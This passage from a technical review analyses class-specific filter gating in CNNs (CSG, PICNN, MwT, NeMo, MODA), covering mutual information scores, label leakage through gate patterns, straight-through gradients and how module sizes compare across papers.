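| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 0.1000 | 0.1 to 0.1 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 0.0016 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 0.1996 | 0.167 to 0.2 | 1.2 |

On CIFAR-10 the cap was set to its minimum, 64 for 64 filters. At a density of 0.1000, classes could share essentially no filters, so this network matched the strict ideal of one class per filter. Training still determined which filters went to each class and how many each class received.

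On ImageNet, by contrast, the cap allowed an average of 100 classes per filter, but the density ended about 60 times lower than the cap. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the approximate projection. The rescaling described above is a likely mechanism. A batch of 256 images leaves out at least 744 of the 1,000 classes, and the gates of those classes shrink whenever another class's gate grows. The total mass was only about 820, less than one fully open filter per class. Many classes must have shared a filter or had only partly open gates.

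On CIFAR-10, where the maximum mutual information score is 0.325, the score rose from 0.112 with standard training to 0.160 with CSG. It also rose on PASCAL VOC, where the standard network scored 0.143, and on ImageNet, from 0.551 to 0.626, although both ImageNet values are far above the score's ceiling. Liang and colleagues also compared the gate matrix with the table of mutual information between each filter and each class, and found that the strongest entries nearly coincided. This match matters because a gate matrix is only a set of learned multipliers and could in principle have little to do with what the filters detect.

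A comparison of feature vectors supports the same conclusion. For each class, Liang and colleagues averaged the filters' activity over correctly classified images and measured the cosine between that average and each row of the gate matrix. (The cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are perpendicular.) Each class's average was most similar to the class's own row. This pattern did not hold for misclassified images, where similarity was high between cars and trucks and between ships and planes. Liang and colleagues suggest that these mistakes come from filters for features that the confused classes share.

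Guo and colleagues got a different result when they trained CSG themselves. On ResNet-18 it lowered the mutual information score on all three datasets they tried:

| Dataset | Standard | CSG | PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.243 |
| PASCAL VOC Part | 0.203 | 0.148 | 0.246 |
| STL-10 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.224 |

Their CSG network also lost 12 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Liang and colleagues had lost none, so the rerun probably didn't reproduce the original training well. The rerun used a different network, weights pretrained on ImageNet and another optimiser, and CSG may be sensitive to such choices. Either way, the evidence that CSG raises the score comes only from the people who designed it.

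### Fixed gates and perpendicular filters

Liang and colleagues also trained 20 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and counted how many filters were exclusive to each class. Each class typically had about six, and the remaining four or so were shared by several classes. They then built a fixed gate matrix with the same pattern, assigning six filters to each of the ten classes and leaving four open to all. For AlexNet, they assigned 25 filters to each class and left six shared.

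These counts are hard to reconcile with the density of 0.1000. Four filters fully open to all ten classes would add 36 to the mass and raise the density to 0.156. Perhaps the 20 networks had a looser cap.

The fixed version places each class's filters side by side, which makes it easier to compare their weights. Liang and colleagues computed the cosine between the weights of every pair of filters. In the standard networks, the larger values were scattered without a pattern. With CSG, they clustered within the class groups, and filters from different groups were almost orthogonal.

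Their explanation starts with the layer below. Suppose it has only two features, wings and wheels, and that plane images contain only wings and car images only wheels. A plane filter must respond strongly to planes, so its weights point towards the wing feature, such as 2 for wings and 0 for wheels, or (2, 0). A car filter is closed for planes on the gated path but open on the standard path. For the two paths to give similar outputs on planes, the car filter should add nothing to the standard path's output, so its weight on wings should be near zero. Weights of (0, 3) would work, and they are perpendicular to (2, 0).

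In a real network the argument holds only roughly. Negative outputs are usually set to zero, so a car filter with weights (−1, 3) also outputs zero on planes, although its cosine with the plane filter is −0.32. Cats and dogs also share many features in the layer below, so a filter that responds to every feature of a cat will also respond to some features of a dog.

Liang and colleagues' second measurement is less convincing. For each class, they picked the filters that responded most strongly to it, then averaged the cosine over pairs of filters picked for different classes. CSG roughly halved this average. But the same filter can be picked for two classes, and a filter's cosine with itself is 1. Standard networks share filters heavily, so some of the drop comes from reduced sharing rather than from a change in the angle between different filters.

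### How the label leaks

The two paths can reach the same answer without similar inputs, because the pattern of open channels can also reveal the label. The explanation of orthogonality wrongly assumes that they need similar inputs.

Suppose every filter outputs 1 on every image, so the channels carry no information. With the gate matrix above, the classifier on the gated path still receives (1, 0, 0, 1) for every plane, (0, 1, 0.2, 0.6) for every ship and (0, 0, 1, 0) for every cat. If its only nonzero weights are 10 from filter 1 to "plane", filter 2 to "ship" and filter 3 to "cat", the gated path classifies every image correctly, with a loss below 0.001.

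The standard path rules out this solution. With every channel open, the network gives every image the same three scores, so its loss is 1.10, no better than guessing.

However, the standard path only requires that the filters together distinguish the classes. It doesn't require each filter to do so for the class in its column. Keep filters 1 to 3 constant at 1, and let filter 4 output 0 for planes, 1 for ships and 2 for cats. Then set the scores as follows:

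$$s_{plane} = 10a_1, \qquad s_{ship} = 10a_2 + 2a_4 - 1, \qquad s_{cat} = 10a_3 + 4a_4 - 4$$

| Image | Standard scores (plane, ship, cat) | Gated scores (plane, ship, cat) |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | **10**, 9, 6 | **10**, −1, −4 |
| Ship | 10, **11**, 10 | 0, **10.2**, 0.4 |
| Cat | 10, 13, **14** | 0, −1, **6** |

Both paths now classify every image correctly. The gate matrix assigns filter 1 to planes, filter 2 mainly to ships and filter 3 mainly to cats, but each of these filters responds the same way to every image, so only filter 4 distinguishes the classes.

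The removal test would not reveal this problem. Deleting filter 1 takes 10 off the plane score, and the network then classifies every plane as a ship, just as it might if filter 1 really detected planes. Fixing filter 1 at its average value would be a better check, because its output is constant and the predictions would not change. The mutual information score would also reveal the problem, since a constant filter scores zero.

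Alternating standard and gated epochs adds little protection beyond what the standard path already gives. The standard loss is absent during a gated epoch, so for a full pass through the data nothing penalizes the network for making its filters less informative. The next standard epoch repairs any damage to the standard path's accuracy. But it doesn't push the network away from a solution like the one in the table, because that solution already classifies every image correctly.

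Guo and colleagues trained both paths at every step, and the gated loss still collapsed early, which is direct evidence that a standard path is not enough. The low loss alone proves little, because a perfectly dedicated network would also have a gated loss near zero. But the loss fell too quickly for the filters to have specialised.

Liang and colleagues don't discuss leakage. Their CIFAR-10 scores suggest that it didn't fill the layer with constant filters, which could not have raised the mutual information score from 0.112 to 0.160. Leakage could still have supplied part of the gated path's accuracy and so weakened the pressure on the filters. That would explain the low scores in the rerun by Guo and colleagues, but poor training would explain them equally well.

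### When does a selection leak?

Researchers who explain predictions by selecting a few input features have run into the same problem. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define it precisely. Let $x_S$ be the values of the selected features. The selection does not leak the label if

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ S \text{ was selected})$$

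In other words, once the selected values are known, learning that the method chose them should add nothing about the label.

They give an example in which the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1. Neither feature alone determines the sum. But a selector can show the first feature when the sum is 2, the second when it is 1 and neither when it is 0. A predictor that has learned this code can always get the sum right from which feature, if any, is visible, without using the feature's value.

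Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values selected. CSG's gates depend on the label, but they can still meet this condition if the open channels already identify the class. If plane filters respond only to planes, their activity already shows that the image is a plane, and knowing that the plane gates were open adds nothing. A perfectly dedicated network therefore doesn't leak. But a network with constant filters can have an equally low gated loss, so minimising that loss doesn't reliably produce a dedicated network.

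### On-off gates in PICNN

PICNN keeps the two paths and the shared classifier, and trains on both paths at every step. Its loss is the standard path's classification error plus $\lambda$ times the gated path's, with $\lambda$ normally set to 2. Ji and colleagues describe PICNN as a more flexible refinement of CSG because it treats the link between a filter and a class as a probability.

Each gate is either open or closed. A learned matrix $P$ holds the probability $p_{yk}$ that filter $k$ is open for class $y$, and the method redraws the gates for each image. If $p_{yk}$ is 0.7, the gate is open for about 70% of the images of class $y$. Training $P$ requires calculating how a small change in $p_{yk}$ would affect the loss, but such a change usually leaves the drawn gate unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

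To get around this, Guo and colleagues draw a number $\epsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and open the gate if $p \ge \epsilon$. They write the result as

$$z = p + \eta, \qquad \eta = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } p \ge \epsilon\\ -p & \text{if } p < \epsilon\end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, $\eta$ is 0.3 and the gate $z$ is 1. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, $\eta$ is −0.7 and the gate is 0. When computing gradients, the method treats $\eta$ as a constant, so $z$ appears to rise one for one with $p$. This assumption is useful but false, because $\eta$ also changes with $p$ and cancels the change in $p$.

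The trick gives the same gradient as the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if a random or threshold unit's output equalled its input, though Guo and colleagues present it as new. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016) uses it for the same purpose as PICNN, setting the gradient through a randomly drawn gate to 1.

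Guo and colleagues justify their approach by comparing it with Gumbel-Softmax, a common way of training through random choices, which they reject as biased. But the straight-through estimator is biased too. Suppose a problem has two classes and one gate, and the correct class leads by 4 points when the gate is open and by 0 when it is closed. The loss is 0.018 with the gate open and 0.693 with it closed, so the correct gradient with respect to $p$ is the difference, −0.675. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at whichever state it draws, which is −0.07 for an open gate and −2 for a closed one. The average is −1.04 when $p$ is 0.5 and −0.26 when $p$ is 0.9, so training moves the gate in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

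The error arises because the loss is curved. If the loss were linear in the on-off units, the slope and the difference would agree. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the straight-through estimator by making this linear approximation. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers also use the name for a cruder practice, replacing the derivative of any step function with a constant. PICNN's rule fits the more principled meaning because its gates are random and $p$ is the probability that a gate opens.

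According to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, the gradient is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer of random units, but not for more layers. PICNN gates only one layer, which is an advantage.

### The comparison with Gumbel-Softmax

Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to the scores of several options and applies a softmax, sharpened so that one option gets nearly all the weight. The result is a close imitation of a random choice, and it has a usable gradient. Guo and colleagues put it in place of their own sampling in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

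| | Gumbel-Softmax | PICNN's sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard path | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy, gated path | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy without the class's filters | 91.0% | 33.3% |
| Mutual information score | 0.240 | 0.243 |

Three of the four results are almost identical, but the fourth is very different. With Gumbel-Softmax, a class's filters were enough to recognise it, but the remaining filters worked nearly as well. With PICNN's sampling, the network depended on the class's own filters.

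Guo and colleagues suggest that the noise and approximation in Gumbel-Softmax cause the gap. Bias alone does not convincingly explain it, since both methods are biased. The methods also differ in that Gumbel-Softmax picks one option from a list, while PICNN decides each gate separately, so a filter can be open to several classes or to none. The experiment used one dataset, one architecture and one extreme sharpness setting (a temperature of 0.01). A milder setting might have closed the gap.

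### A label from the network's own prediction

PICNN replaces the true label with a pseudo-label, a class drawn at random according to the standard path's probabilities, and uses that class's row of $P$ to set the gates. If the standard path gives 0.6 to plane, 0.3 to ship and 0.1 to cat, an image of a plane gets the plane gates 60% of the time and the ship gates 30% of the time. The same trick as before lets gradients pass through the draw, so the gated loss also trains the standard path's prediction. These gradients pass through two random steps, the choice of class and the choice of gates, and the straight-through estimator can then produce gradients that point in the wrong direction.

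Early in training, the predictions are close to random, so the gates contain almost no information about the true class. As the standard path improves, the pseudo-label matches the true label more often. With pseudo-labels, the gated loss declined gradually instead of collapsing at the start. The gated path can also run on new, unlabeled images, which CSG's gated path can't do.

With pseudo-labels, the gates can reveal only information that the standard path already has, but by the end of training this is a great deal. Suppose the standard path is right on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and very confident, so the pseudo-label is also right 95% of the time. A gated path with constant filters could infer the pseudo-label from the gate pattern and output it. It would be 95% accurate, and if the errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes, its loss could be as low as 0.31, compared with 2.30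 for guessing. The constant-filter network in the table above would also still work with pseudo-labels, because its standard path is always right.

In PICNN's ResNet-18, the gated path was 94.8% accurate and the standard path 95.1%. Guo and colleagues take the gated path's accuracy as one sign that the groups of filters are class-specific. But a path that copied the standard path's answers would also have similar accuracy.

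Similar copying has occurred in methods that train one network to select the important parts of an input and another to predict the label from the selection. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selecting network had identified the digit and encoded it in the choice of pixel, and the predicting network had learned to decode it.

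Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises larger selections. Under these conditions, the optimal selector never picks more than one feature. In PICNN, the standard path and $P$ together act as the selector, and the 128 filters are more than enough to encode the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But PICNN doesn't penalise the number of open gates, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

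Without the penalty, the network might not learn dedicated filters. If every probability in $P$ rose to 1, the two paths would be identical, and both losses could still be low. Requiring each filter's probabilities to add up to 1 across the classes would prevent this, but it is unclear from the published equations whether they must. If they needn't, gates close only where closing them reduces the gated loss. When the standard path has correctly identified a plane, closing the ship filters reduces that loss because it removes evidence for the wrong answer. The pressure to dedicate filters would then come partly from the information that the gates pass on.

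Some copying may be built into the method, but copying can't explain all of the results. Across six architectures and three datasets, PICNN's mutual information score was higher than the standard network's in 17 of 18 comparisons. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 also tended to increase the score, with little effect on accuracy. Constant filters would have pushed the score towards zero. So the filters did become more informative about individual classes, even if the gated path's accuracy is poor evidence of it.

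### Testing for a leak

One way to measure leakage is to retrain a model after destroying the information it is supposed to use. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for networks that first predict named concepts, such as "has wings", and then predict the class from those concepts. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so the labels are no longer related to the image or its class. Accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, and anything higher is leakage. One established method, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final classifier picked up class information from the exact strength of each concept's activation.

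An equivalent test for CSG would give every image a random label, use that label to set the gates and have the gated path predict it. Since the images contain no information about the random labels, any above-chance accuracy on new images must come from the gates. PICNN would pass this test even if it did copy, because its standard path can't predict random labels on new images and so has no label information to pass on.

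Jethani and colleagues offer a check that would work for both. They train a separate classifier on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. The pattern of hidden features is therefore unrelated to the class, so the classifier can't learn the code, and its accuracy on the selected features shows how much information about the class their values contain. A classifier retrained on the selections would not work as a check, because it could learn the code from them. In the constant-filter network above, the separate classifier would fail to recognise cats from filter 3 alone.

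An easier test of PICNN is to apply the wrong gates on purpose. If a photograph of a ship goes through the plane gates and the gated path predicts "plane" with high confidence, the gates are determining the prediction. If the plane filters are dedicated to planes, they should barely activate, and the prediction should have low confidence. Guo and colleagues don't report predictions with mismatched gates.

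## Can classes be kept apart through every layer?

CSG and PICNN gate only the last convolutional layer. In the layers below, images of planes and ships can still pass through the same filters. The methods that try to separate classes in every layer come from software engineering. Programmers divide a program into modules so that they can reuse one part without the rest, and some researchers want to do the same with neural networks. A developer who only needs to tell cats from dogs could then reuse only the cat and dog modules from a ten-class network.

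*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) sorts methods for dividing a network into modules by whether they do so before, during or after training. Dividing a trained network is difficult because its classes share filters. Qi and colleagues tested CNNSplitter, which searches a trained network for the filters each class needs. Its modules kept 57% of the filters on average, and two modules had a coupling (Jaccard overlap) of 0.58. The team therefore switched to dividing the network during training.

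### Gates computed from the image

Modularizing while Training (MwT) puts a small mask generator beside every convolutional layer. For each image, the generator produces a mask, which is a list of gates, one per filter. It averages each channel of the layer's input to a single number and feeds these numbers into a fully connected layer with one output per filter. A tanh function then maps each output to between −1 and 1, and negative values are set to zero. For example, an output of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.46, and an output of −0.3 gives a gate of 0, which is closed.

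CSG looks up its gates by the image's true label. MwT computes them from the image, so the same gates work on new images and the label never enters the network. The label matters only in the loss, which compares the masks of different images by their cosine (zero if they have no open filter in common). Let $m_p$ be the mask of image $p$. The cohesion loss and the coupling loss are

$$L_{coh} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{c}\ \operatorname{mean}_{p,q\,\in\, c}\ \cos(m_p, m_q)$$

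$$L_{coup} = \operatorname{mean}_{c \ne c'}\ \operatorname{mean}_{p\,\in\, c,\ q\,\in\, c'}\ \cos(m_p, m_q)$$

and the full loss is $L_{CE} + \alpha L_{coh} + \beta L_{coup}$, where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss. Qi and colleagues use cosines because the Jaccard index, with which they measure the finished modules, works on sets and has no gradient.

Suppose a layer has three filters and a training batch contains two planes and two ships:

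| Image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Plane B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ship A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ship B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The cosine is 0.96 between the planes and 0.80 between the ships. These average 0.88, so the cohesion loss is 0.12. Of the four plane–ship pairs, plane A and ship A have a cosine of 0.36, plane B and ship A have 0.48, and the two pairs with ship B have zero. The coupling loss is the average of these four cosines, 0.21. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the settings for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two terms add 0.375 to the classification loss. If training closes filter 2 for ship A, the cohesion loss falls to 0.02 and the coupling loss to zero, so the two terms add only 0.01.

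The coupling loss would not be enough by itself. It would be zero if plane A used only filter 1, plane B only filter 2 and both ships only filter 3, but the planes would share no filters and their module would need two filters instead of one. Qi and colleagues saw this when they left out the cohesion loss. Cohesion fell quickly along with coupling, and the modules grew.

### Cutting out the modules

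After training, MwT runs all the training images of a class through the network. A filter joins the class's module if its gate is above zero for more than 90% of these images. In the example, only one of the two ships uses filter 2, so the ship module is filter 3 and the plane module is filters 1 and 2.

The threshold accounts for a good part of the measured separation. In the same trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% cut the average module from 37% of the filters to 25%, and the coupling from 0.36 to 0.24. At 90%, a filter that 80% of cat images use does not count as a cat filter.

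Networks such as ResNet-18 add the output of some layers to the output of earlier ones, channel by channel, but a module may have kept different channels in the two layers. MwT fills the gaps with channels of zeros, which take almost no computation. CNNSplitter instead keeps extra filters so that the channels match.

### How separate are MwT's modules?

Qi and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits that also has ten classes. Averaged over the four networks, cohesion was 0.96, coupling was 0.24, and a module kept 21% of the filters. A standard network also has high cohesion, because it uses most of its filters on every image, so the difference MwT makes is in the coupling.

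The ten modules keep 21% of the filters each, about twice the 10% they could average at most if they shared none. Together they cover 83% of the filters. The other 17% belong to no class, and each filter in use serves about 2.5 classes on average. In CSG's last layer on CIFAR-10, by comparison, the gates assigned each filter essentially to one class.

Random sets containing 21% of the filters would have a coupling of about 0.11, so MwT's modules overlap about twice as much as chance would predict. Part of the excess could come from layers that keep far more than 21% of their filters, as early layers may. The coupling is low mainly because the modules are small, and there is no sign that training keeps the classes' filters separate.

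Training with MwT takes about twice as long as standard training, averaging 107 minutes instead of 53 on two smaller networks. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the extra weights and losses. The weights are unlikely to be the main cause, because a mask generator has one weight for each pair of input and output channels, while a layer of three-by-three filters has nine, so the generators add only about a ninth more weights. Qi and colleagues also noticed that the graphics processor was less than 70% busy during MwT, compared with nearly 100% during standard training, so a better implementation might recover some of the time. MwT is still a faster way to get modules than CNNSplitter, which needs another 177 minutes after standard training.

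### Concentrating on the worst overlaps

Some of the same researchers have since changed how the losses combine. Bi, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NeMo*, argue that simply adding them makes training hard to balance, especially in large networks. They take the average cosine within each class, $h_c$, and between each pair of classes, $o_{cc'}$, and replace MwT's two losses with

$$L_{con} = -\log\frac{H}{H + O}, \qquad H = \operatorname{mean}_c\, e^{h_c/\tau}, \qquad O = \operatorname{mean}_{c\ne c'}\, e^{o_{cc'}/\tau}$$

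where $\tau$ is usually 0.2. For the four images above, $H$ is 88, $O$ is 2.9 and the loss is 0.03.

The exponential gives more weight to larger overlaps between classes. A pair of classes with a cosine of 0.5 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with 0.1, whereas MwT weights them equally. For cohesion, though, it oddly gives the most weight to classes whose images already agree. In the example, the planes, at 0.96, get more weight than the ships, at 0.80.

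Across four convolutional networks and two datasets, the modules kept an average of 12.8% of the filters, compared with 17.6% for MwT. Average coupling fell from 0.23 to 0.20, but on CIFAR-10 coupling rose from 0.18 to 0.20 for VGG-16 and from 0.14 to 0.25 for a plainer network.

The gain was larger for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with densely connected layers instead of convolutional filters. Bi and colleagues therefore put a gate on each neuron. On CIFAR-10, a module from one such network kept 8% of the neurons and had a coupling of 0.08, compared with 21% and 0.22 for an adapted version of MwT. Training typically took 30% to 70% longer.

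### MODA separates the activations themselves

A mask can separate two classes without making the filters more specific. Suppose a filter outputs 5 for both planes and ships, and the mask multiplies that output by 0.8 for planes and 0 for ships. The next layer receives 4 for planes and 0 for ships, so the filter counts as a plane filter even though it responds equally to both. When MwT cuts out a module, it discards the mask generators, and the next layer then receives 5 for both classes. This may be one reason models assembled from MwT modules perform poorly until they are retrained.

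Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, remove the masks altogether. Their method, MODA, averages each channel to one number per filter and applies its losses to those numbers. It does the same with the outputs of neurons in dense layers, which MwT leaves alone. If $y_p$ is the list of activations for image $p$ in one layer, the three losses are

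$$L_{aff} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{c}\ \operatorname{mean}_{p,q\,\in\, c}\ \cos(y_p, y_q)$$

$$L_{dis} = \operatorname{mean}_{c \ne c'}\ \operatorname{mean}_{p\,\in\, c,\ q\,\in\, c'}\ \cos(y_p, y_q)$$

$$L_{com} = \operatorname{mean}_{c}\ \operatorname{mean}_{p\,\in\, c}\ \lVert y_p\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert y_p\rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations, none of which is negative. MODA averages each loss over the layers and adds them to the classification loss with weights of 1, 1 and 0.3.

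The affinity loss, $L_{aff}$, is MwT's cohesion loss with activations in place of masks. It keeps images of the same class from activating different filters. The dispersion loss, $L_{dis}$, is the coupling loss with the same substitution, and it keeps different classes from relying on the same filters. Because no gate can suppress its output, a plane filter can reduce this loss only by responding weakly to ships.

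The compactness loss, $L_{com}$, reduces weak activations that have little effect on the cosine. Suppose an image of a plane produces activations of (2, 0, 0.1) in three filters and an image of a ship produces (0, 2, 0.1). Their cosine is only 0.0025, so the dispersion loss is almost satisfied. But MODA counts a filter as active whenever its output is not zero, and puts it in a class's module if it is active for at least 90% of the class's training images. If enough images of planes and ships produced activations like these, filter 3 would end up in both modules. The compactness loss pushes the 0.1 down as hard as the 2, so the smaller activation can reach zero sooner.

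In principle, the network could lower the compactness loss without turning off any filters. Dividing all of one layer's outputs by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts that layer's compactness loss to a tenth. In practice, the loss still helps modestly. Adding it shrank the average module of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 3.6% of the network's weights to 2.7%, and reduced module size by about 18% on average across all the networks and datasets.

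MODA adds no weights to the network and trains faster than MwT. On average, it took 33% longer than standard training, while MwT took 79% longer in the same experiments.

### Why MwT's modules measure 17% in one paper and 52% in the other

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Ngo and colleagues report that an average MODA module contains 2.7% of the network and that two modules share 1.4% of it. For MwT, they report 52.2% and 50.5%. Qi and colleagues found that MwT's modules kept only 17.3% of the network in the same setting, but the two groups counted different things.

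Qi and colleagues count filters, while Ngo and colleagues count individual weights. Each filter has a separate slice of weights for each channel it receives, so dropping a filter also removes the matching slice from every filter in the next layer. A module that keeps 17.3% of the filters in each layer therefore keeps about 3.0% of the convolutional weights (17.3% of 17.3%).

The 52% makes more sense once the dense layers are included. Ngo and colleagues' VGG-16 has about 34 million weights, of which 43.8% are convolutional. This fits a common layout in which the last 512 channels feed a dense layer of 4,096 units, followed by another 4,096 units and then the ten class scores. MwT copies the dense layers into every module. A module can lose only the dense weights attached to filters missing from its last convolutional layer.

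If one applies Qi and colleagues' module size and coupling evenly to every convolutional layer of this network, the result is as follows (the figures are rounded):

| Part of VGG-16 | Share of all weights | In one MwT module | Shared by two modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 43.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| First dense layer | 6.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Other dense layers | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
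| Total | 100% | 52.4% | 50.5% |

These totals almost exactly match what Ngo and colleagues measured, so the papers do not conflict. MODA's modules are about 19 times smaller, but almost all of that apparent advantage comes from dense layers that MwT is not designed to divide. Without those copied layers, which make up 50% of the network's weights, an MwT module holds about 2.2% of the weights, slightly less than MODA's 2.7%.

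The copied layers add substantially to a module's storage but much less to its computation, because a dense weight is used once per image, while a convolutional filter is applied at many positions. When Ngo and colleagues combined modules into smaller classifiers, MODA's classifiers had 71% fewer weights than MwT's but needed only 6% fewer operations.

The original VGG-16 probably didn't have these large dense layers, because Qi and colleagues report that it uses 315 million operations per image, and the convolutional layers alone account for about 313 million. ResNet-18 has very few dense weights, so it gives a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers that Ngo and colleagues assembled with MODA had 47% fewer weights than MwT's, so MODA does seem to produce smaller modules, but only by a factor of about two.

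Ngo and colleagues divide the shared weights by the size of the whole network, which makes the overlap between modules look small. Each module is only about 2.7% of the network, so an overlap of 1.4% means that a typical pair has about half its weights in common. In MwT's modules, less than a quarter of the weights outside the copied layers are shared.

### The layer at which the routes separate

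MODA applies its losses to every layer, but it separates classes mainly in the later ones. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a pair of modules shares over 99% of its weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in each of the last three.

The small overall overlap hides sharing in the early layers because those layers have few weights. The first three convolutional layers hold only 0.3% of this network's weights, compared with 21% for the last three, so two classes can share their first three layers completely and still appear almost entirely separate. The figure for the last layers also slightly understates the overlap because it counts weights rather than filters. If two modules shared 4% of the filters in each of two consecutive layers, or about 20 out of 512, they would share only 0.16% of the weights between those layers.

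Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the edges and textures that every class needs, as in standard networks. The early layers also have fewer filters to divide among the classes. Two lists of non-negative filter activations have a cosine of zero only if no filter is active in both, so complete separation requires a private set of filters for each class. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer, so each of ten classes would have about six to detect every colour and edge it needs. Complete separation of 100 classes would be impossible in that layer because there are fewer filters than classes.

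Other researchers leave the early layers shared. Bi and colleagues kept the whole first block of their vision transformers in every module, to protect accuracy, and divided only the remaining 11 blocks. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) build the split into the architecture. All classes share the convolutional layers, but the dense layers after them are split into ten pathways with no connections between them. For each image, the loss is the logarithm of the total activity in the dense layers minus the logarithm of the activity in the correct pathway. If the correct pathway produces half of the activity, the loss is 0.69, and it reaches zero only when the other nine are inactive.

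Cutting the connections between pathways reduces the number of weights. In the network for handwritten digits, each of the ten pathways has 64 neurons followed by 32, so the connections between the two layers fall from 204,800 to 20,480. Bazhenov and colleagues also trained a version with the same loss that kept all the connections, and it was equally accurate on the digits, at 98.15%. However, their separated network reached only about 66% on CIFAR-10, so the digit result is evidence only about easy images.

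### What happens with a hundred classes

Qi and colleagues tested MwT only on ten-class datasets. Ngo and colleagues went further and trained MODA on CIFAR-100 and on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes:

| Network | Dataset | Module size | Shared by two modules | Shared part of a module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 58% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 8.8% | 7.7% | 88% |
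| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 14.6% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99% |

On ImageNet, the separation failed in ResNet-18, MobileNet and VGG-16. A ResNet-18 module is practically the whole network, and modules in the smaller MobileNet kept 84% of the weights. A VGG-16 module has only 8.8% of the weights, but it could still contain most of the convolutional layers, because they hold only 11% of the 135 million weights in the version for larger images. In addition, 88% of the VGG-16 module is shared with other modules.

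The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has just as many and its modules stayed much smaller. Image size may contribute, because a filter counts as active if it responds anywhere in the image, and a larger image gives it more places to respond. If that is the main problem, many shared filters may be only weakly active, and ignoring weak responses would produce smaller modules. Bi and colleagues also had trouble with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their vision transformers became less accurate as the number of classes grew, which they attributed to having fewer neurons for each class. Relaxing the coupling loss helped only partly.

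Similarity between classes also seems to matter. Ngo and colleagues trained the same three networks on 100 breeds of dog, and in each of them a module shared slightly more of its weights than it did with random classes (94% instead of 88% for VGG-16, for example), as expected if dogs need many of the same features. Yet the losses in MwT and MODA don't account for similarity, and push two breeds of terrier apart as hard as a terrier and a truck. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) leaves the class labels out of the routing loss and lets groups of neurons compete for images. In its networks, classes from the same broad category ended up in the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

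## Do learned gates separate classes without being told to?

MwT computes its gates from the image, but its losses use the labels to push different classes onto different filters. An older line of research trains gates without such losses. These gates are meant to save computation by skipping filters that are of little use for a given image, such as dog-breed filters on a photograph of a truck. Training still uses the labels to measure classification error, but no term in the loss favors sending images of one class along the same route.

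Gates that aren't trained to separate classes can still separate images, but usually into broad categories such as animals and man-made objects. Some separate almost nothing, because training can meet a limit on computation by closing the same gates for every image.

### How a gate skips a layer

Veit and Belongie (2017), in *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs*, put gates on whole layers of a ResNet. Each layer in a ResNet adds its result to its own input, so an image can skip the layer and still reach the next one. If $x_{l-1}$ is the input to layer $l$, $F_l$ is the layer's computation and $z_l$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1, then

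$$x_l = x_{l-1} + z_l\, F_l(x_{l-1})$$

Like MwT's mask generators, the gate uses the average of each input channel. Two small fully connected layers turn these averages into a score for running the layer and a score for skipping it. In a 101-layer network, the gates add 0.04% to the computation.

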